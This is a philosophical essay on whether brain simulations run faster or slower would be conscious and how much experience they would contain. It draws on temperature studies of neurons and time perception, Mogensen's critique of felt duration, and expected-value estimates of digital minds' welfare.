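Suppose engineers double the detail of a brain simulation, so that each simulated second takes twice as many operations. The run speed halves, although every transistor in the computer switches as fast as before. On a causal-powers view, experience depends on a physical process, so the speed that matters is the speed of that process and not the run speed. We can measure it against the process's usual pace:

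process speed = clock time the process normally takes ÷ clock time it takes now

If a brain activity normally lasts 100 milliseconds and a device goes through the same activity in 0.1 milliseconds, the device has a process speed of 1,000. A simulation of that activity could have a run speed of 1,000 without containing any process of the relevant kind, in which case it would have no process speed.

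### Five cases

The table compares the two main views, assuming that the simulations perform the right computation, if there is one, and that timing isn't part of that computation.

| Case | Computational functionalism | Biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|
| Digital brain simulation at a run speed of 1,000 | Conscious. Silent on how much experience each second of clock time contains. | Not conscious by running the program. |
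| The same simulation at a run speed of one thousandth | Conscious, with the same silence. | Not conscious by running the program. |
| Non-biological device with the brain's relevant causal powers, working 1,000 times faster | Conscious if it performs the right computation. | Searle's version: conscious, if such a device is possible. Silent on whether it is. Strict version: not conscious, because it isn't biological. |
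| Living brain, slightly warmed or cooled | Conscious while the computation survives. Silent on whether time feels different. | Conscious while the relevant processes survive. Silent on which they are and how far their rates can change. |
| Digital simulation paused for a year | Conscious before and after the pause, with no new experience during it. Silent on whether an experience can span the pause. | Not conscious before, during or after the pause by running the program. |

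Changing the speed of the simulations doesn't change whether they count as conscious under either view. The fast device is the hard case for biological naturalists, because its description may be contradictory. If the rates of the brain's processes are among the brain's causal powers, nothing can have those powers and work 1,000 times faster than a brain.

### Is speed one of the brain's causal powers?

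A faster device could arguably still have the power to produce consciousness, just as a stomach that digested a pizza in 14 seconds instead of four hours would still digest it. If every process in the device sped up by the same factor, each cause would still produce its usual effect in the usual order, and the relative durations of events would stay the same. Only a comparison with something outside the device would show that it was fast, and a biological naturalist who thinks that consciousness belongs to the process itself has little reason to care about that comparison.

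Light is a less encouraging example. If the charges that produce visible light oscillated 1,000 times faster, they would produce X-rays. X-rays are the same kind of wave as visible light, but we can't see them because the molecules in our eyes haven't sped up too. So whether a faster process keeps its powers depends partly on what it has to act on. If experience arises from neurons acting on one another, they can all speed up together, but if it also depends on something with a fixed rate, a faster device might fail to produce it.

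Searle compared the powers required of an artificial brain to an engine's power output, which is the work it does per second. Taken literally, the comparison sets a minimum speed for a conscious device but no maximum, so the fast device would qualify. That probably reads too much into the analogy, because a weak engine in a low gear still moves the car slowly, and Searle never said what in the mind corresponds to the car's speed.

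The best argument for counting rates among the powers comes from chemistry. An ion channel, a protein that lets charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, opens at a certain rate because of its structure. To make it open 1,000 times faster at the same temperature, engineers would need a different molecule. The time a chemical takes to diffuse across a gap grows with the square of the distance, so to cut that time 1,000-fold without changing the chemical, they would also have to make the gap about 32 times narrower. The gap at a typical synapse between two neurons is about 20 nanometres wide, and narrowing it that much would leave about 0.6 nanometres, little more than the width of the signalling molecules. If experience needs the brain's own chemistry, as some biological naturalists suspect, a device 1,000 times faster probably couldn't have experiences.

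A biological naturalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that the exact molecules don't matter, only what they do to one another. A computational functionalist will then ask why a simulation isn't good enough. The biological naturalist can answer that waves of real ions moving 1,000 times faster would still be waves of ions, whereas a simulation contains none. It is therefore consistent to hold that what a process is made of matters but its rate doesn't. But nobody has shown that this is true of experience, and it would be odd to be confident that the material matters while having no view on whether the rate does.

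### What temperature does to neurons

Engineers can't yet build the fast device, but biologists can change the speed of real neurons by warming or cooling them. The usual measure of the effect is the temperature coefficient, Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C:

Q10 = (rate when warmer ÷ rate when cooler)^(10 ÷ temperature difference in °C)

Many biological processes have a Q10 between 1.5 and 4, according to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023). Suppose a neuron fires 100 times a second at 37 °C and its firing has a Q10 of 2.5, meaning the rate is multiplied by 2.5 for each 10 °C rise. At 39 °C, a high fever, it would fire about 120 times a second (100 × 2.5^0.2). At 27 °C it would fire 40 times a second.

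Slowing one neuron does not necessarily slow an animal's behavior. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, looked for the part of the zebra finch brain that sets the pace of its song. A male finch repeats a motif, a fixed sequence of sounds lasting half a second to a second. A brain region called HVC sends signals to another, RA, which drives the neurons that control the voice. Long and Fee fitted ten birds with a tiny electrical device that cooled HVC on both sides of the brain.

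Every bird sang more slowly, and the motifs lengthened by 16.9% to 44.9%. Over the first 6.5 °C of cooling, they lengthened by an average of 2.83% per degree, which would stretch an 800-millisecond motif to about 947 milliseconds. Both the sounds and the silences between them stretched, the silences slightly more. Apart from their length, the sounds hardly changed, whereas a recording played that slowly would drop noticeably in pitch.

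Long and Fee then cooled RA in four birds. In anaesthetised birds, a drop of 10 °C made RA neurons fire their regular pulses 2.5 times more slowly (a Q10 of 2.5). But after Long and Fee corrected for the slight cooling of HVC, cooling RA had no detectable effect on the timing of the song. They suggest that HVC neurons set one another off in a chain, each firing one burst of about six milliseconds per motif. On this account, cooling HVC adds a small delay at each step of the chain, and RA follows HVC's timing.

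Behaviour may not show how fast a conscious process is running. A listener could tell from the song that HVC had slowed down, but not that the regular firing in RA had. If experience depended on a process like the firing in RA, that process could run at less than half speed without slowing the animal's behaviour.

Brains also change temperature naturally. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, showed male finches a female and found that HVC warmed by an average of 0.94 °C within two minutes. Their song motifs shortened by about 3% per degree. The first motifs a male sang to the female, when he seemed most intent on her, were no faster than those he sang alone. His song sped up only as his brain warmed, so excitement by itself doesn't explain the change.

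### Is the faster process still the same process?

Crabs tolerate much larger temperature changes. Three groups of neurons in a crab's stomach nervous system fire in turn to produce the pyloric rhythm. Marder reports that the rhythm speeds up as the temperature rises from 7 to 23 °C but keeps its pattern. Recordings made at different temperatures look almost the same when scaled to the same cycle length. This looks like the uniform speed-up that the fast device would need.

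But warming changes how the underlying mechanism works as well as how fast it runs. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built 36 computer models of the circuit that kept the rhythm intact from 10 to 25 °C. Each type of ion channel has its own Q10, so warming the models changed the relative sizes of the electrical currents. In one model neuron, the sodium current more than doubled while one of the calcium currents fell by about half. A current that helped to end each burst of firing at 10 °C might no longer do so at 25 °C, so blocking it could have quite different effects at the two temperatures.

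Whether the warm circuit has the same causal powers as the cold one then depends on the level of description. Its neurons still fire in the same order and proportions, but different currents produce the firing. A functionalist can say that the organisation has survived. A biological naturalist who locates the powers in the details of the currents would have to say that they have changed, even in a living animal that has only warmed up. That seems too strict for a theory of consciousness, since our brains change temperature every day without obvious loss. This suggests that if experience depends on biology, it depends on something that can survive considerable change in the biological details.

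Temperature can change the speed of neural activity only within limits. At high enough temperatures the crab's rhythm breaks down, in a different way in each animal. Cooling HVC by up to 5 °C stretched the canaries' song, but *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that with further cooling many syllables broke into shorter pieces. Mammals are more sensitive, and O’Leary and Marder (2014) note in *Temperature-robust neural activity using feedback control of ion channel expression* that a change of only a few degrees can disrupt a mammal's neural activity enough to cause unconsciousness or death.

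### Does time feel different to a warmer brain?

In the 1930s the physiologist Hudson Hoagland asked his wife to count out seconds while she had a fever. She counted faster when her temperature was higher, and Hoagland proposed that the brain keeps time with a chemical clock. If so, warming people should make them say a minute has passed before it has.

Wearden and Penton-Voak (1995), in *Feeling the heat*, reviewed experiments from 1927 to 1993 and found that in almost every case people timed things as if their internal clocks ran faster when their bodies were warmer than normal. The few studies of cooling found the reverse. Hines, Poulter and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency matters*, describe two experiments in enough detail to calculate the Q10 that a chemical clock would need. In one, Hancock warmed people's heads with a heated helmet. In the other, Baddeley tested divers before and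 after they got cold.

| Experiment | Temperature change | Interval to produce | Average result | Q10 a chemical clock would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated helmet | 0.8 °C warmer | 1 second | 0.98 seconds, against 1.06 without heating | 2.5 |
| Heated helmet | 0.8 °C warmer | 41 seconds | 40.0 seconds, against 46.0 without heating | 5.7 |
| Cold divers | 1.3 °C cooler | 1 minute | About 70 seconds, against 64 when warmer | 2.0 |

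Two of these values are typical of biological processes, but the third is too high. A single clock at a given temperature should also speed up by the same proportion whether it is timing one second or 41. This suggests that something besides a warmer clock affected the longer interval, but it doesn't refute Hoagland, because the temperature changes were so small that modest measurement errors make a big difference to the Q10. Aschoff, who kept people in an underground isolation unit for days, found that someone a few tenths of a degree warmer might reproduce a ten-second interval a second sooner. Even if the difference was half a degree, that would require a Q10 of about 8.

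Wearden and Penton-Voak think the most promising explanation is that heat makes people more aroused. Heart rate, a rough sign of arousal, gives mixed evidence. Among Baddeley's 20 divers, 16 counted faster when they were warmer, but only 12 did when their hearts beat faster. However, in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019) put people in a hot tub at 38 °C, and the participants' heart rates rose along with their temperatures. The participants reproduced a practised interval too quickly at the end of the session, after their bodies had warmed up, so the feel of hot water alone doesn't explain the result. It is harder to separate the effect of temperature from that of arousal.

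These experiments measured when people pressed a button or stopped counting, not felt duration, which is how long an experience feels. A feverish person who stops at 40 seconds has misjudged the interval, but those 40 seconds need not have felt any longer. People can also misjudge time without a change in temperature. Penton-Voak, Edwards and colleagues found that playing people a rapid series of clicks changed their judgements of short durations by about 10%.

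Experiments on rats show that a judgement of duration can follow the speed of one brain region while other processes keep their normal pace. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, recorded from the striatum, deep in the brain, while rats sorted intervals into long and short. When activity there ran faster, the rats judged the same interval to be longer. *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023) reports that cooling or warming the striatum slowed down or sped up both its activity and the rats' judgements, but did not change their movements in the same way. A conscious device in which everything ran 1,000 times faster would be a different case, and we can't learn how it would feel from experiments on warm or cold people.

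### How far could a living brain speed up?

The biological speed-ups are tiny compared with those people imagine for software. The finch that sees a female speeds up by about 3%. A crab's pyloric rhythm can run two to three times faster, but only across a temperature range of about 15 °C, and a change that large would kill a person. With a Q10 of 2.5, a process speed of 1,000 would require warming a brain by about 75 °C, to 112 °C. Even a process speed of 20, which would match the run speed of the 2023 cortex simulation, would require a brain at about 70 °C, well above the temperature at which its proteins stop working.

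We therefore have no experience of a conscious process running even twice as fast as a normal human brain. We know from warming and cooling that consciousness survives small changes in speed. It would be rash to assume that it would also survive a 1,000-fold increase, but equally rash to conclude that no conscious process could run faster than our proteins allow. That limit comes from the materials evolution had available, and a different material might not share it.

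### Is a slow computer slow, or just waiting?

Cooling a neuron slows its physical changes, because its ion channels take longer to open and close. Slowing a computer's clock mainly lengthens the wait between changes. At each tick, signals spread through the chip's transistors and settle into a new state, and then the chip waits for the next tick.

Suppose a chip's clock ticks a billion times a second, so each step lasts one nanosecond. The chip's signals settle in 0.8 nanoseconds, and it waits for the remaining 0.2. If an engineer slows the clock to a million ticks a second, each step lasts 1,000 nanoseconds, but the signals still settle in about 0.8 and the chip waits for the other 999.2. The chip now runs 1,000 times slower, though its signals change as quickly as before.

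If those changes are what matters, a simulation with a slow clock is more like one that somebody keeps pausing. Suppose its normal run speed is 1. With the slow clock, it takes 1,000 days to simulate one day and spends nearly all of that time waiting. An operator could instead run it at full speed for one day and pause it for 999. The computer makes the same changes in both cases, and each change takes the same time. Only when it waits differs. Anyone who thinks that a year's pause adds no experience has a good reason to think that a slower clock adds none either.

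Pauses may be part of a process, as the silences in a finch's song are part of the song, but a chip's waits are different. Activity in HVC appears to continue through the song's silences and determine how long they last, which would explain why they lengthen when HVC is cold. While a chip waits, its calculation doesn't advance, and an outside signal determines when it resumes.

A better objection is that a waiting chip is still physically active. Seth notes that it uses energy to hold its state. If holding a state contributed to experience, the length of the wait could matter. Integrated information theory also allows for this, because it includes a rule for choosing the time interval over which to assess a system. For a computational functionalist, though, the held state matters only because of its effect at the next tick.

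The argument about waiting doesn't extend to large speed-ups. If the signals in the example take 0.8 nanoseconds to settle, removing every wait would make the chip only 1.25 times faster. A run speed of 1,000 would need quicker transistors, less work per simulated second, or many more transistors working at once. Quicker transistors would speed up the physical changes themselves. If more transistors worked in parallel, each change would take as long as before, but the simulation would finish sooner because more changes would happen at the same time.

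Two simulations could both have a run speed of 1,000 even though one computer does each step faster and the other does more steps at once. A computational functionalist can usually ignore this difference, but it matters to someone who thinks that experience comes from the hardware, because only the first computer contains a faster version of the same physical process.

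## How much experience would a fast or slow simulated mind have?

If a court sentences a simulated person with a run speed of 1,000 to four years in prison, the prisoner spends 4,000 simulated years in jail if the court means clock time, but only about 35 hours of clock time if it means simulated time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2014 and proposed a principle of subjective rate of time: when the duration of an experience matters morally in its own right, we should count its subjective duration. For a conscious brain simulation, this amounts to simulated time, not how long the prisoner thinks the experience has lasted.

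Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the principle without arguing for it. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, tries to supply an argument. It objects that writers who notice the distinction usually just assume that subjective time is the one that matters.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. They think subjective time is the correct measure of how much well-being someone gains from extra life. If so, a mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human's and was as happy as a typical person would gain as much in an hour as the person does in six weeks. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary, and they worry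 that such beings could have stronger claims to scarce resources than we do.

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. A biological naturalist rejects that assumption, so they don't need to dispute multiplying the amount of experience by the run speed. If a simulation has no experience because it lacks the brain's causal powers, it still has none when run at 1,000 times the speed.

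Even people who accept the assumption doubt that super-beneficiaries will matter soon. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. Most doubted that digital minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years.

### How long is a pain?

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that simulations are conscious, but he rejects the claim that a pain that *feels* longer is worse for that reason alone, even when its intensity and clock time are the same. He thinks mistaken beliefs about duration don't matter either, since someone who has six minutes of pain but believes it lasted five is no better off. He mostly criticizes arguments for felt duration instead of defending clock time directly, and he presents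 the article as a challenge to anyone who disagrees.

Relativity seems to make trouble for the idea that a pain has any definite clock time, because observers moving relative to one another can disagree about how much time separates two events. Mogensen deals with this in a footnote by using proper time, the time that an ideal clock travelling with the sufferer would record. Suppose a passenger on a spaceship has a headache that lasts 60 minutes by the ship's clock, while the ship passes Earth at 80% of the speed of light. Measured from Earth, it lasts longer:

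Earth time = ship time ÷ √(1 − v²/c²) = 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 minutes

Here v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light. Observers on Earth measure the headache as lasting 100 minutes, but they agree that the ship's clock recorded 60, so there is no dispute about its proper duration.

Proper time and time from the sufferer's point of view can easily differ, though *The Subject in Subjective Time* raises the worry that they are the same. If two computers side by side run the same simulation at different speeds for an hour, an hour of proper time passes for both, but the faster one gets through much more simulated time. Relativity slows a ship's clock along with its passengers, whereas slowing a simulation doesn't slow the clock on the wall.

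### Simone and her copies

Many people's confidence in felt duration comes from thinking about simulations, so Mogensen describes one in detail. From Simone's birth to her death, tiny probes record everything that happens in her nervous system, down to the molecules. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, changing only the clock speed of the hardware. Some runs take decades and others less than an hour. If Simone lived to 80, a run that took an hour would have a run speed of about 700,000.

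Each copy has the same experiences as Simone, and each life feels the same from the inside, so it seems natural to conclude that the lives are equally good as far as feelings go. If they are, clock time can't be what matters, because the lives take very different amounts of it, and felt duration looks like the best alternative. Mogensen accepts that the move to felt duration is plausible if the lives are equally good, and he examines two reasons for thinking that they are.

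One is that the copies can't tell their lives apart. To make this precise, we need a way to match the moments of one life with those of another. If we match them by the clock, the lives are easy to tell apart, since ten minutes after the start Simone is a newborn and her fastest copy is 13. If we match them by stage of life, the lives are indistinguishable, but we have assumed that subjective time is the right way to match them. A neutral definition would allow any one-to-one matching, as long as the subject couldn't tell the matched moments apart.

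Mogensen gives a counterexample to the idea that experiences indistinguishable in this sense must be equally bad. One mind exists for one second, in constant pain, and remembers only the last few milliseconds. Another mind is exactly like it but exists for two seconds. We can match each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one, so that 0.3 seconds goes with 0.6 seconds. Each moment feels the same as the one it is matched with. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse, because it lasts twice as long.

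This defeats the argument from indistinguishability as Mogensen states it, but it doesn't favour clock time, because the two-second pain is longer by either measure. Both minds run at the same speed, and the few milliseconds that each experiences as the present are equally long, so the longer-lived mind has twice as many of them. To separate the two measures, we would have to compare the one-second pain with the same pain run at half speed, and people already disagree about that case.

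Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) avoids matching moments by using the simpler principle that two experiences are equally good or bad if what it is like to have them is exactly the same. A defender of this principle can say that a two-second pain is different to live through as a whole, even if a mind with almost no memory could never notice the difference. But then what an experience is like includes how much of it there is, and someone who prefers clock time will say that a slow copy of Simone has more experience.

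### Does the same computation mean the same welfare?

The other reason to think Simone's copies have equally good lives is that they all perform the same computation. If a mind is a Turing computation, in which only the order of the states matters, it may seem that its speed can't affect how good or bad its experiences are.

Mogensen replies that this "fetishizes a well-known limitation" of abstract computational models. Even defenders of the computational theory answer critics such as van Gelder and Port that they can add facts about timing to the model. Experience unfolds in time, so a model that leaves out time is incomplete. The omission doesn't show that timing is irrelevant to experience.

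The reply is a good answer to anyone who infers that time is irrelevant merely because the model omits it. But it doesn't show that clock time affects how bad a pain is. Mogensen needs a further argument to persuade a functionalist who has other reasons to think the model contains everything that matters.

The case doesn't depend on computers either. In the 2023 working paper, also called *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen credits Bradford Saad with pointing out that we could imagine biological minds going through the same physical changes at different speeds. *The Subject in Subjective Time* uses the example of a warlock who casts a slow-motion spell on someone's whole body. A biological naturalist can't dismiss this example by saying that simulations feel nothing.

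Suppose the spell stretches a ten-minute conversation to twenty minutes. If the victim's experience kept its old pace, she would finish experiencing the conversation when it was only half over. The thesis calls this absurd and concludes that experience must slow down along with the brain's processes. This seems right, but Mogensen can agree. The dispute is about value, such as whether the spell would make a headache twice as bad. Measured by clock time, it would, although everything in the victim's mind would happen just as it would have without the spell, and she couldn't detect the change by attending to the pain.

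Measuring experience in clock time also implies that an operator could create almost unlimited happiness or suffering, without doing any more computing, by running more and more minds more and more slowly. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that, up to speeds well above a human's, doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice the hardware. So the same hardware could run one mind at a run speed of 1,000, a thousand minds at a run speed of 1, or, with enough memory to store them, a million minds at a thousandth. Each arrangement produces 1,000 hours of experience per hour if we count simulated time, but if we count clock time, they produce one hour, a thousand hours and a million hours respectively. A defender of clock time could accept this implication, but it is at least as hard to believe as anything that follows from counting simulated time.

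### What makes a pain feel longer?

Mogensen mainly argues that we don't know what felt duration is, and that it stops seeming important once we have a theory of it. He considers two theories.

According to cognitivism, which the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips defend, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds cognitivism plausible as an explanation of this feeling, but he can't see why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts have sped up relative to outside events. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense, for example by adding fear, but then the pain would be worse because it was more intense.

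Cognitivism fits the claim that the lives of Simone's copies all feel equally long. If an operator speeds up a simulated world along with the person in it, her thoughts keep the same pace relative to events, so nothing seems to slow down. But the theory doesn't explain why we should care about how long a life feels.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* favours a cognitive theory but still holds that subjective time matters. It suggests that well-being is valuable only because it is valuable *to* someone, so we should ask how much well-being there is for a given amount of the subject. On this view, a faster mind has more well-being in each hour, but there is also more of the subject in that hour. The thesis acknowledges a difficulty raised by Mogensen, which is that if people simply are their feelings, the subject and the well-being are the same thing.

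On the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme's quantum theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film. Each frame feels equally long, so an event that fills more frames feels longer. Mogensen objects to judging how bad pain is by counting its frames, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible and would have no frames to count. If we treated any unbroken stretch as a single experience, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

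He suggests two better explanations of why the number of frames might matter. The first is that more frames might let someone feel brief peaks of pain that would otherwise average out. If a pain's badness is the square of its intensity, a pain that lasts one moment at intensity 8 and another at intensity 2 has a total badness of 64 + 4 = 68. If the two moments blur together at intensity 5, the total is 25 + 25 = 50. Finer frames would therefore make a varying pain worse, but not a steady pain.

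Alternatively, experience might consist of short bursts with unconscious gaps between them that we don't notice. If each burst stays the same length, faster frames leave less room for gaps, so pain fills more of each second. There is a limit to how much worse this can make a pain:

maximum increase = 1 + (length of gap ÷ length of burst)

If bursts last 10 milliseconds and gaps last 30, closing the gaps makes the pain at most four times as bad. For a pain to become 1,000 times as bad, our conscious moments would have to fill only a thousandth of our waking lives. A computer that sped everything up equally would also shorten the bursts, so pain would fill the same share of each second. Mogensen also points out that under this explanation, pain is still measured by clock time, and the only thing corrected is a mistake about when the pain is present.

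### Frames, ticks and waiting chips

Mogensen summarised his argument in a forum post, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, and answered several objections there. One came from Jason Schukraft, who studied how the experience of time varies between animals. Schukraft argued that if two people get the same electric shock, the intensity of the pain each feels matters, not the strength of the current, and he saw no reason to treat duration differently. Mogensen replies that the comparison instead supports distinguishing how long a sensation lasts from how long its cause lasts. If someone touches a hot stove, the length of the burning sensation matters more than how long the hand was on the stove, but we can still measure the sensation in clock time.

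A reader compared Mogensen's definition of indistinguishable experiences to calling two ranges of numbers indistinguishable whenever we can match their numbers one to one. We can match the numbers between 0 and 1 with those between 0 and 2 in this way, but the ranges are not the same. Mogensen replied that his definition also requires the subject to be unable to tell the matched moments apart.

Another reader asked what would happen if the bursts of experience were instantaneous. Their combined clock time would then be zero, however many there were, and a lifetime of pain would count for nothing. The reader suggested counting the bursts instead, so that running a simulation faster or slower wouldn't change the total. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he would have to think about more. His first reaction was to compare it to the oddity of events with zero probability that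 could still happen.

In a 2016 blog post, Pruss defended counting in a different way, arguing that any pleasure or pain that lasts for some time must consist of a finite number of pieces. If so, all Simone's copies could have the same number of pieces. But a piece can last for some time, and Pruss described the problem this creates in a 2020 post. If the ticks of your brain's internal clock last twice as long as mine, and we are both enjoying ourselves, you seem to get twice as much pleasure from each tick.

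A reader named Vasco argued that time comes in indivisible units and that each unit contains one state of the mind. On this view, two minds with the same experiences must take the same amount of time to have them, so Simone's case is impossible. Mogensen answered that a frame of experience, or a step of a computation, could last for many units. If the units were as short as Vasco suggested, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, a computer step of one nanosecond would last for about 2 × 10³⁴ of them. A slower computer could spread the same steps over more units, so indivisible units of time would not rule out Simone's case.

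The most damaging objection is that a chip with a slower clock just waits longer between changes. A reader argued that this waiting is no more morally relevant than a period of unconsciousness, and Mogensen did not reply to this in the discussion. The objection applies to Simone's case because the operator changes her copies' speed by adjusting the clock. Mogensen's own account of bursts and gaps also seems to support it. If only time filled with experience counts, and a chip produces experience only while its signals are changing, slowing the clock spreads Simone's pain out without adding to it.

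This would make clock time and simulated time give the same result for slow-clocked simulations, but they would still give different results for fast ones. If faster transistors made each change take a thousandth of the time, pain would fill a thousandth of the clock time it did before.

### Adding up the uncertainty

Nobody knows whether a brain simulation would be conscious, or which measure of duration is right. One way to handle this is to calculate an expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. As a unit, take the amount of experience a person has in an hour. If a simulation is conscious and simulated time is the right measure, an hour of clock time contains as many of these units as its run speed. If clock time is right, it contains one. So:

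expected hours per clock hour = chance of consciousness × (chance that simulated time is right × run speed + chance that clock time is right × 1)

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the simulation is conscious and, if it is, each measure has a 0.5 chance of being right. At a run speed of 1,000, the expected experience is 0.2 × (0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1) = 100.1 human-equivalent hours. At a run speed of a thousandth, it is 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.1 hours.

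These probabilities are only illustrations, but the table shows how much the inputs matter. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90% chance that computer systems capable of experience are possible in principle, not that a particular simulation has experiences. The survey also probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously. On the measure of duration, the nearest published figures are about animals. Schukraft put the chance of morally relevant differences in the rate of experience between species at 70%, while Mogensen suggested 10% to 30%.

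| Chance of consciousness | Chance that simulated time is right | Run speed | Expected human-equivalent hours per clock hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 100.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 20.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 |

A high run speed can outweigh a low probability of consciousness because the expected amount of experience grows in proportion to both. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the simulation feels nothing and gives even odds on the measure of duration. At a run speed of 1,000, they should still expect five hours of experience for each hour the simulation runs. With the same even odds, the chance of consciousness has to fall below about one in 500 before the simulation counts for less than a person, or below about one in 500,000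 at a run speed of a million. A biological naturalist can ignore speed altogether only if they are completely certain that the simulation feels nothing.

The slow simulation still has an expected value of about 0.1 per clock hour because clock time might be the right measure. But it takes 1,000 clock hours to simulate one hour, so each simulated hour has an expected value of about 100, compared with only 0.1 at a run speed of 1,000. An operator who had to simulate one painful day should therefore run it as fast as possible. This shortens the pain in clock time without lengthening it in simulated time, so the operator need not decide which measure is right.

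The calculation also uses the same chance of consciousness at every speed, although experience might depend on the physical rates at which a process works. It counts hours of experience regardless of whether they are good or bad, and Caviola and Saad's experts reached no consensus on whether digital minds' welfare would be positive overall. In the working paper, Mogensen adds that perhaps neither kind of duration matters fundamentally. Longer pains might normally be worse because of some deeper property that has nothing to do with time, and the formula does not account for that possibility.

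The choice of unit is also open to dispute. The calculation treats the value of a human hour as fixed, which makes a fast simulation's hour worth 500.5 human hours on average if the simulation is conscious. If we instead fix the value of the simulation's hour, a human hour is worth either the same amount or a thousandth as much. That averages to about half, so the simulation's hour is worth only about two human hours. The probabilities are the same in both calculations. The human hour is a natural unit because we know what one is like, but we don't know that it has the same value under both theories of duration.

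Some people distrust any calculation in which a tiny probability of an enormous amount can outweigh everything else. If run speeds had no limit, even a one-in-a-billion chance that simulations are conscious could make them more important than all living people. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but any threshold seems arbitrary, and a small drop in someone's confidence could then remove an enormous number of expected hours of experience from the calculation.
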